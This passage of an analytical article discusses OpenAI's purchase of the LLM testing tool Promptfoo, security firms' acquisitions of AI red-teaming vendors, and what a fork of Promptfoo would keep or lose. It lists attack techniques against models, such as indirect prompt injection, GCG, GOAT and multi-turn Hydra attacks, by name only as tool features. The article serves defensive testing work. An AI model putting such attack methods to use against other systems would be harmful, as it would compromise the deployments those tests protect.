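Development of Promptfoo has continued. Its repository had 8,187 commits in April, and a fork's copy from August had 8,699. The project had about 22,000 GitHub stars in June and about 27,000 on 9 November, according to Ecosyste.ms and Agent Security Index. In May, Promptfoo's *Anthropic* page still gave detailed instructions for testing Claude models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

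The front page also kept its invitation to contribute code. These sources don't separate OpenAI employees' work from outsiders' work, so it is unclear whether outside pull requests now wait longer or fail more often.

An instruction page does not prove that Promptfoo treats OpenAI's and competitors' models equally. A better check would compare how many days Promptfoo takes to support new models from OpenAI and from its competitors, before and after March 2026. Anyone could do this, because the release history is public. If support for competitors' models began to take much longer, that would be evidence of favouritism, even if every connector still worked.

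### Security companies are buying testers too

OpenAI is unusual among the buyers because it develops models, while most of the others sell computer security. According to Agent Security Index, Zscaler announced on 3 November 2025 that it was buying SPLX, which sells red teaming for AI assistants and agents. Sacra also lists Check Point's purchase of Lakera, the company behind the Gandalf game, and SentinelOne's agreement to buy Prompt Security. These buyers already sell security products to large companies and can sell them AI testing too.

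On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced an agreement to buy Dreadnode, whose agent study produced the results on Llama Scout. CrowdStrike did not disclose the price, but Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of about $95 million. CrowdStrike expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in January 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *CrowdStrike To Buy Dreadnode, Fiddler AI To Boost AI Trust* (2026).

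CrowdStrike plans to add Dreadnode's tests to Falcon, its main security platform. A weakness found in testing would then lead to a recommended rule for protecting the live system, and data from the tests would help train CrowdStrike's own security models. Customers could benefit from getting a defence as well as a list of faults, and CrowdStrike could gain a growing private collection of attacks and results. Exame points out that these are plans, not independent evidence that the combination works.

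CrowdStrike advertises more than 100 attack strategies in what it is buying, while Agent Security Index listed more than 70 in the same month, along with 600 transforms. Some of the techniques are also in garak and PyRIT.

These purchases affect ordinary users differently from OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo. Agent Security Index classes SPLX and Dreadnode as commercial platforms, so their customers mainly depend on a contract. Promptfoo is a free tool with hundreds of contributors, and its users have the right to copy it and continue the project without OpenAI.

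### How much a fork would protect users

The right to fork the code is already easy to use. Ecosyste.ms counted 1,947 forks of Promptfoo in June 2026, so OpenAI couldn't withdraw the published code. Most of these forks are probably personal copies that people made to try something or prepare a pull request, so the count doesn't show how many groups are ready to maintain a competitor.

A fork could keep the test runner, the connectors and the plugins that work with the user's own models. Its developers could remove the monthly limit on local runs. They could also copy improvements from the official version as long as OpenAI publishes them under the MIT license.

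The hosted tests are a different matter. According to *Data Handling and Privacy*, these tests can't run locally in the free version:

- all the plugins for harmful content and bias, and those for subjects such as medicine, finance and insurance
- several security plugins, including those for indirect prompt injection and for users reaching data or functions that they shouldn't be able to
- several attack strategies, including GOAT, GCG, and Hydra, which adapts its attacks over several turns

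A fork would include the code that calls Promptfoo's servers but not the service that runs on them. If OpenAI closed that service to forks, their developers would have to write their own attack generators and graders and pay for the models that run them. The missing tests include some of the most useful ones for agents and long conversations. Promptfoo already runs these tests on customers' own servers under its on-premise plan, so the free version lacks them at least as much for commercial reasons as for technical ones.

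A fork would also start without Promptfoo's staff. The company had 23 employees at the time of the sale, not all of them engineers, and they knew how the parts of the software worked together. Volunteers could learn this, but they would also have to keep dozens of connectors working. The fork would need a new name, and existing users would still get OpenAI's version whenever they installed "promptfoo".

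The protection is therefore good for a company that uses Promptfoo to compare prompts or runs only local plugins with its own models, but weak for one that relies on the hosted attacks. A fork of garak or PyRIT would probably lose less than a fork of Promptfoo, because both are designed to run on the user's own computer with models the user chooses, though the fork would still need people to review new attacks.

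The possibility of a fork may also influence an owner even if nobody ever makes one. If OpenAI made the free version of Promptfoo noticeably worse, a competitor such as a security company could take the last good release, hire a few engineers and offer it as the neutral alternative. That threat is more believable for Promptfoo than for a small research tool, because Promptfoo has a large audience and companies already pay for its service. Users can find out how much a fork would help by running their usual tests with remote generation turned off and noting which ones are no longer available.
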